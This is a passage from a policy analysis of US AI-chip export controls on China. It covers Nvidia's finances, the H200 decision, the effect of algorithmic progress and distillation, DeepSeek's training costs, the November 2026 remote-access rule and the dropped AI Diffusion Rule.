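In May 2025 Huang warned of a "tremendous loss" if American companies could not compete for a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*). Nvidia had just written $5.5 billion off its inventory after the government required licences for the H20 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Such losses raise the fear that American products will be weaker in the future, because chip companies pay for research on new designs out of current sales.

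Nvidia did lose revenue, but its later accounts give little sign that the loss left its research short of money. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the revenue of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

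| Amount | Per quarter | Share of Nvidia's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of possible H200 sales in China, $10 billion a year | $2.5 billion | about 2 per cent |
| Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market, $50 billion a year | $12.5 billion | about 11 per cent |
| Nvidia's actual payments to shareholders | $28.1 billion | about 24 per cent |

Even if Nvidia had captured the entire market Huang described, the extra revenue would have been less than half of what the company returned to shareholders. A company with that much spare cash can pay for more research if it expects the research to be worthwhile. Nvidia may also have replaced some of the lost sales by selling to other customers, since shortages of manufacturing capacity limited how many chips it could supply.

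Nvidia, however, is an unusually favourable case. A company that depends more on China and has not benefited from the AI boom might have to cut research when it loses Chinese customers. Measuring that harm would require comparing research spending at exposed and unexposed companies before and after 2022, and separating the effect of the controls from that of the boom. Research on other kinds of regulation is only a rough guide. Abiri cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness and some gains in cleaner technology, but those rules mostly raise production costs, whereas export controls take away customers.

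### Whether older chips are safe to sell

Sacks called the H20 "deprecated" and the H200 "lagging". The administration justified the H200 decision partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest. Bessent still held a version of this view on 20 November 2026, a few days after the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access. He told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips.

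Bessent wanted Washington to guard the newest chips closely but thought it could safely sell the older ones. PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that, a week before the CNBC interview, he had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from China. Two days after the interview, he demanded to know who at Nvidia was responsible for breaches of the export rules, as CBS News' *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played* (2026) reported.

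This makes some sense if the aim is to stay ahead, but a lag in quality does not limit quantity. If the performance of the best chip doubled every year, a chip 18 months behind would be about 35 per cent as powerful. A buyer could match the newer chip's raw performance with about 2.8 older ones, but would need more electricity and more complicated networking. Huang himself told Patel that China has abundant energy and can "gang up more chips".

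Huang also said that today's models were "largely trained on Hopper", the generation to which the H200 belongs. He argued that Chinese chips of similar quality were already good enough, so a ban could achieve little. But if Hopper chips can train today's leading models, they are not harmless just because newer chips exist. Patel objected that any additional computing power helps a laboratory train better models and run more copies of them. He was concerned about models that find unknown flaws in software, because a million copies of such a model are more dangerous than a thousand. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

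Kessler defended the policy by pointing to how few chips had been shipped. His written testimony to Congress in July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), discussed enforcement and money and made no case for selling chips. Under questioning, he confirmed that Chinese companies had bought some H200s but said there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that considers even limited sales a serious risk. His agency had already approved nearly 880,000 chips. Deliveries were low in large part because of Beijing's reluctance, which American policy could not count on to last. With so few deliveries, there is also little evidence on whether older chips are safe to sell.

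### Computing power as a poor measure of danger

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the assumption behind the controls that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. Many military systems need far less computing power than large language models. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models have. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The paper also describes a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to identify the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

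These examples show that chip controls cannot stop every military use of AI, but not that controls fail against uses that need large models or many copies of one. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained leading language models on chips that complied with the controls. This evidence is weaker because the early limits let through powerful chips such as the H800. Gupta and Reddie do not claim that computing power is irrelevant.

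Their political argument applies more directly to the events of 2025. Washington never defined precisely what harm the thresholds were meant to prevent, so officials could relax them without showing that the harm had become less likely. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it stressed the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie say the H200 decision likewise became a negotiation over business interests and competitiveness. This adds to Olson's theory of small, motivated groups, because an industry can press for a higher threshold more easily when officials have no agreed test for refusing it.

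Gupta and Reddie also think that thresholds give political influence to the companies that own the infrastructure being measured. This fits Nvidia poorly, since the thresholds reduced its sales and it fought them, but it fits AI developers and cloud companies better. Huang made a similar complaint when he asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose a market to benefit another.

Gupta and Reddie propose that the government define the dangerous abilities, test models for them, and set the chip thresholds from the results. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions of use and the hardware. A test for cyberattacks, for example, would measure how often and how quickly a model produces working exploits. Gupta and Reddie concede that developers could tailor their models to the tests, and that those who run the tests would gain power. Their method would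 not necessarily favour more exports. If a model could find software vulnerabilities automatically on a cluster of mid-range chips, they would have the Commerce Department update its thresholds at once to cover that hardware, however far behind Nvidia's newest products it was.

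## The case that technology was defeating the controls anyway

Some critics doubt that Washington's decisions in 2025 mattered much. They argue that the controls were already losing their effect because engineers kept reducing the number of chips needed to build a capable model. The idea spread after DeepSeek released two strong and cheaply trained models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Allen told Congress that many commentators in the United States and China had concluded that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI and that high performance did not require huge numbers of the best chips. He saw some merit in the first claim but called the second wrong.

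In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached the more modest conclusion that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot prevent all the gains from better algorithms.

### How better methods stretch a fixed number of chips

Researchers measure this progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better training data may account for more of this reduction than better algorithms do.

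The range of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites combines estimates of different things. The lowest comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied models released between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times a year by comparing models' estimated general ability with the computing power used to train them. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, Barnett's institute. It tracks the least computing power anyone had used to reach a given benchmark score, for models from 2023 to 2025.

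These rates determine how long a shortage of chips can hold a laboratory back. Suppose its supply of chips is fixed, and the model it wants to build needs k times more computing power than they provide. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the laboratory can build the model after t years, where

t = log k / log r

| Source | Yearly reduction (r) | What it covers | Wait if short by 10 times | Wait if short by 100 times |
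|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | Pre-training only | 25 months | 50 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Mostly pre-training | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | All stages of training | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | Catching up with existing models | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 | Catching up with existing models | 7 months | 13 months |

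Making the shortage ten times worse only doubles the wait, so tighter limits are unlikely to block a capability permanently.

MIRI's figures are the most relevant to China in one respect, because a laboratory short of chips usually tries to match an existing model. They are also shaky, with yearly reductions ranging from about 2 times to nearly 30,000 times for particular levels of ability. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. When the author excluded them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader also suspected that developers had tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's best guess has an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, so no single rate is a sound basis for policy.

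Barnett expects that if this progress continues, controls on computing power will eventually become unworkable, for example once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. He notes that a leading model may now take 10,000 chips to train. Going from 10,000 chips to one would take more than eight years at the lowest rate in the table and a little over two at the highest.

### What DeepSeek did, and with which chips

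The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes pre-training V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The whole training run cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. This design, called mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic required. DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for much of the work and overlapped calculation with communication so that the chips spent less time waiting for data.

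Sanderson and colleagues compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, roughly 11 times as many as V3, on the better H100. They warned that the two models differed in several ways, and if Llama was as wasteful as MIRI's critic thought, the comparison overstates V3's efficiency.

V3 looks less exceptional beside the general fall in training costs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model with V3's design would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic and wants stricter controls, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly where falling costs should have put it. He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year and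 that V3 was somewhat weaker than the leading American models, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as those models had a year earlier. He gave the cost of Anthropic's comparable model only as a few tens of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot check the comparison closely.

R1 attracted more public attention than V3, although DeepSeek needed far less computing power to make it from V3's base model. The company used reinforcement learning, giving the model problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reported that a preliminary version's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training. R1 cost $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of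 DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Amodei thought such low costs would be temporary. Because the method was new, he argued, small sums still bought large improvements, and several companies could match the leaders until the leaders began to spend heavily on it.

In its published account, DeepSeek mentions only chips that seem to have been legal when it acquired them. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm from which DeepSeek grew, bought 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls and an unknown number of H800s afterwards. DeepSeek used A100s to prepare for R1 and H800s to train it. Nvidia confirmed that those H800s had arrived before restrictions on that chip took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

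American officials and Nvidia disagree about which other chips DeepSeek had. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the officials said in June 2025 that the company had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s combined. Any H100s would have been smuggled, but the H20s were still legal when he wrote. He guessed that this total would be a third to a half of what the major American companies had. If so, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how a laboratory would manage with very few chips.

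DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed that a small cluster of weakened chips could produce a model nearly as good as the best. But they did not test the October 2023 rule, which banned further sales of those chips.

### Learning from other companies' models

A laboratory can also save computing power by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In the original method, the weaker model learned to reproduce the probabilities that the stronger one assigned to possible answers. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, developers now usually send questions to the stronger model over the internet and train on its replies. They benefit from the computing power its owner used, without needing the owner's chips. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability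 for about 3 per cent of the computing power.

The method needs relatively little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's model Claude, less than 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text.

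In 2026, analysts still disagreed about how much of China's AI progress distillation explained. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found developers using increasingly sophisticated methods as China tried to offset its chip shortage, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepted that outputs from leading models give a useful head start in reasoning, but thought Chinese laboratories would not suffer much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?* predicted that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

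Epoch AI takes a position between these two, and thinks distillation could reduce the computing power needed for broad ability several times over, but probably not tenfold. The savings shrink as developers try to fit the same abilities into smaller models. DeepSeek's distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8 for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9.

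Distillation helps a laboratory catch up, but only after someone else has built a stronger model. It is therefore a bigger problem for a policy of denying China a particular ability than for a policy of staying ahead. American companies could respond by restricting access to their best models, without any change to chip controls. This would work less well if developers can learn from models that anyone may download. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects that practice to continue.

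### Why efficiency also rewards those with more chips

American laboratories can use the same improvements. Amodei argued that when a discovery halves the cost of training, companies spend at least as much as before and build a better model. If everyone's chips become ten times as useful, a laboratory with ten times as many chips as a rival still has ten times the effective computing power.

The wait in the earlier calculation also grows if the leader keeps buying chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Suppose the leader's computing power grows at that rate, while a follower starts with a tenth as much and never gets more. If both become ten times as efficient each year, the follower matches the leader's first model 12 months after it is built. The wait is 20 months for the model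 the leader builds a year later, and 29 months for the one built the year after that.

Some improvements also work better on large clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times in a tiny training run and 26 times in a run thirty times larger. The paper's estimates for today's largest models are much less certain because they extrapolate far beyond the experiments. In their own small experiments, Sanderson and colleagues found that some techniques together cut the computing power needed by a factor of up to 3.5, while others made small models worse and helped only as the models grew. They think the biggest advances have often been techniques that need scale, which favours laboratories that can afford large tests.

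Those laboratories are mostly American. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A shortage of chips may push engineers to take risks that richer rivals avoid, but Epoch AI doubts this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

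Companies also need chips to run models after training. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, so controls can hardly stop someone from using a single copy. Serving millions of customers, or running many copies for research, takes far more chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of better methods and hardware. But reasoning models like R1 write much longer answers, which uses up some of the saving. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, noted that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Companies with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less need to divide the work that way.

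### What the view has to show about 2025

This view explains the events of 2025 only if China could already match American capability under the controls then in force, and officials loosened them for that reason. Continued Chinese progress is not enough evidence, since the controls could have been slowing it.

The best evidence for the first point is how closely Chinese models followed American ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* said that Chinese models, especially those that anyone can download, seemed to have caught up with or passed their counterparts elsewhere. Epoch AI, however, found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a laboratory with about a quarter of the leader's computing power would be expected to lag by seven months.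 The leading Chinese laboratories may have had about that much, or they may have had less and made up the difference through distillation and good engineering.

Chinese developers also relied heavily on American hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western chips to train more than 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. A small lag with those chips does not show that China could have done without them.

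A Chinese model that matched the best American ones in 2026 would not show that the controls had already stopped working when Trump approved the H200 in December 2025. scaling01 thought in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the American lead had become less clear after Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu, suggested that the gap might be widening.

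The order of events fits poorly with the second point. Three months after R1 appeared, the government tightened the controls by requiring licences for the H20. It would have had little reason to do so if it had concluded from DeepSeek that chips no longer mattered. When officials later defended the H200 decision on technical grounds, they cited Huawei's hardware. That argument depends on how many good chips China could make, which falling training costs do not change.

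## The case that the controls bent and recovered

Washington loosened the controls in 2025, officials and legislators who objected put pressure on the administration, and in November 2026 it tightened some of the rules again. On another reading, which gives more weight to that response than to the loosening, the controls survive political pressure because enough people in government want to keep them.

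The law firm Morrison Foerster comes close to this view in its advice to clients. It concedes that the controls have developed in "fits and starts" but sees a clear trend towards wider restrictions since October 2022. Some observers had expected frequent changes. When BIS corrected its first rule in October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that export controls would "remain a moving target" because the technology was changing quickly. CNAS (2023) presented this as a necessity, not a weakness. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that updates would come at least once a year.

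Some controls also stayed in force during the loosest period. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it later reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. But the main evidence for recovery is the interim final rule of November 2026, which restricted remote access for the first time.

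### How Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

Remote access allowed a company in Beijing to train a model on Nvidia chips that a data centre in Malaysia had lawfully imported. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing remote access to computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS left those opinions in place after it introduced the chip controls in October 2022, so a Chinese company could rent the chips that it could no longer import.

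The government knew early that Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on remote access in October 2023. Fourteen months later, rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities were still only a proposal, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) noted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the restrictions on shipping chips. Companies such as Megaspeed, in Singapore, built businesses on providing this access.

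Legal doubts may explain some of the delay. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, many people thought BIS lacked the authority to regulate remote access, which helped a bill granting that authority pass the House in January 2026. BIS acted before the bill became law, by controlling the chips in the data centre instead of the service the data centre sells. If the 2018 export control law allows this, BIS could have used the same method years earlier.

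### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will review applications case by case.

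The requirement continues to apply after delivery, so if a data centre later starts serving such customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

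Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, since chips used for recommendations can later be used to train a language model.

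The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when the customer has no connection with China. BIS says these countries present an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore obtain chips more easily than a local competitor, which gives American providers a commercial reason to support this part of the rule.

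The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and Marco Rubio held both posts when the rule appeared. The Commerce Department can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

The new rule also affects chip factories and the companies that package finished chips. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which exports need a licence.

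AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and Morrison Foerster give these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | The grace period ends for shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing services must have a licence or stop |

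### How many chips the limit allows

The rule defines "significant" computing power as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit allows 757 H100s, and a 758th would put the total 656 points over it. The numbers are the same for the H200, which has the same TPP.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP of about 32.4 million is 2.7 times the limit. But a cluster of 757 H800s could do the same work more slowly. The final training run used 2,788,000 chip-hours, so it would take the smaller cluster about five months instead of two, assuming its chips worked as efficiently. The limit is a greater obstacle to the largest models. A training run that occupied 10,000 H100s for three months would take 757 of them more than three years.

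A company cannot avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several connected sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as a single system. But it seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 757 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would help little in training one large model, but it could work well for inference, because each copy of a finished model needs relatively few chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and run their models abroad.

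Better algorithms will also weaken the limit unless BIS keeps lowering it. Even at the lowest estimate of progress, a threefold gain each year, 757 chips would do a year from now what about 2,270 do today, which is more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. Supporters of the resilience view can fairly say that BIS has revised its technical limits before, but their argument depends on BIS continuing to do so.

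### Why Washington acted when it did

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules and sends them to other departments for comment. But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). McGuire called this unprecedented for a Commerce Department rule. He took it as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end" and that the White House had forced it to publish, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said his department and others had pushed for months for action on chip exports, but Commerce had stood in the way.

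Other reporting makes the dispute look less one-sided. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that Commerce was completing such a rule. It added that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if Commerce had worked slowly on a rule and lost control of it once the pressure grew.

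That pressure came partly from the scandal behind Huang's resignation, which involved a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. This counts against the resilience view, because a system that needs a scandal to correct itself is not very reliable. But the scandal probably affected when the rule came out, and perhaps how strict it was, rather than creating the policy. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that officials were preparing restrictions and might show them to industry as early as September.

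The diplomatic timing is better evidence of resilience. The administration announced the rule in the week Trump was due to visit China, and officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, Washington had eased the H20 restriction during trade talks and shelved another rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The new rule took effect within days, and AIAIAI.FYI still listed its deadlines on 5 December, which suggests that the administration did not announce it just to trade it away at the summit.

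Congress also applied pressure. The rule came too late to win votes in the midterm elections on 3 November, but a new Congress was due to meet in January. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of how the administration had handled the risk of diversion. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had exploited the loopholes for years.

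Voters played no visible part in these events, as Olson's theory would predict. The opposition to looser controls came from departments and committees whose members could gain influence, or avoid blame, by demanding stricter ones. These are also small groups with a strong interest in the outcome, which explains how a policy can tighten with little public attention. But their positions can change. Bessent pressed for the new rule, though he had treated the H20 control as a bargaining tool the year before.

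### The first weeks

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries if the rule slows investment. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government responded on 18 November that data centres had to comply with the American rules. Its cooperation matters because, without local help, American officials would struggle to learn who is using a foreign data centre.

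AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. This suggests that data-centre operators expect the government to enforce the rule. The figure is early and combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones that may go ahead if the companies obtain licences. The better test will come after 17 February, when BIS has to decide what to do about data centres that still serve Chinese customers without a licence.

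### How much the controls recovered

The claim that the controls recovered is hard to refute if any later tightening counts as recovery, because governments eventually revise most policies. A fairer test is how quickly the government corrected weaknesses in the controls and whether it restored the restrictions it had given up.

BIS was slow to deal with remote access. It closed the loophole for the A800 and H800 a year after its first rule, but remote access remained open for more than four years after that rule, and for 37 months after BIS had publicly described the problem. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* blames the faults in the early rules on a tendency to underestimate how well China could work around technical limits. That explains why officials missed some gaps, but not why they left remote access open after they had identified the problem.

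Still, delay does less lasting damage with rented chips than with exported ones. A company that rents chips loses their computing power when its access ends, and keeps only the models it trained and what it learned from training them. If BIS enforces the rule, Washington can recover more control over remote access than over chips already in China.

The November rule did not restore what Washington had given up in 2025. It formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced a small part of it with licences for the five countries. It also left H200 sales lawful. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule (2026), companies can still apply to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they meet certain conditions. That TPP limit is more than four times the October 2023 threshold of 4,800. When Moolenaar welcomed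 the November rule, he said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That was true of Blackwell chips, but the H200 had also been off limits until December 2025.

The two policies could work against each other. If Chinese laboratories lose access to large clusters abroad, they will have more reason to import H200s, and BIS would also review those applications case by case. Beijing's reluctance to allow the imports might then matter more than the American rule.

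The administration could also undo the new restrictions as easily as it introduced them, with an announcement like the one that halted the AI Diffusion Rule. It might not even need to, because case-by-case review allows BIS to approve large numbers of licences without changing the rule's text. By McGuire's account, the Commerce Department, which runs BIS, had fought against publishing the rule.

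## Why the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped and what deals with other countries replaced it

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration then negotiated access to chips with one country at a time, starting with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

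### How the rule divided the world

The earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of China, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addressed large clusters of chips anywhere in the world. BIS reasoned that every export of advanced chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, and that Chinese companies were already buying through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It therefore required a licence for exports to every destination, with exemptions for buyers it trusted.

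The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier, which could get chips by four main routes. The last column of the table shows each limit divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832.

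| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with notice to BIS but no licence | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | about 49,900 |
| National validated end users: companies that pass a security review | 633 million TPP for each company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
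| Universal validated end users: companies from the top tier that pass a similar review | 7 per cent of the company's computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25 per cent in all of them together | depends on the company |

The law firm Perkins Coie put the national cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, but a country could obtain far more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips. Validated companies also had their own allowances, which did not count towards the cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Three such companies in one country could together have held about 960,000 H100s in 2027.

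BIS set the validated companies' allowances to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It also expected the national cap to keep other buyers short of the frontier. Yet the cap alone allowed a good deal. A training run of 10²⁶ operations was the level at which BIS thought models became markedly more dangerous. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster would need

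10²⁶ / (49,900 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds

or about 59 days. In practice many owners would have shared the chips, but the cap did not rule out such a project.

The rule also controlled model weights (a trained model's parameters) for the first time. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. Exporting the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused for countries outside the top tier. This applied even to foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules. BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody gains by stealing a model when a better one is free. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that these exemptions gave middle-tier countries a reason to favour open models, which Chinese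 companies such as DeepSeek were already supplying.

### What American companies objected to

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, and said it would do nothing for security because it controlled technology already found in gaming computers. The complaint about gaming is weak, because the rule extended an existing exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country outside the bottom tier.

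Oracle, which sells cloud computing around the world, made a more detailed case against the rule. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), its executive vice-president Ken Glueck accepted that Washington should restrict the use of chips for weapons of mass destruction and the most advanced models. But he thought BIS had also restricted ordinary, harmless cloud services, such as fraud detection for banks. Validated companies would also have to meet FedRAMP High, an American security standard for the government's most sensitive unclassified data, which few commercial data centres met. He added that the largest data centres use so much electricity that nobody could hide one, so officials could regulate those few sites directly.

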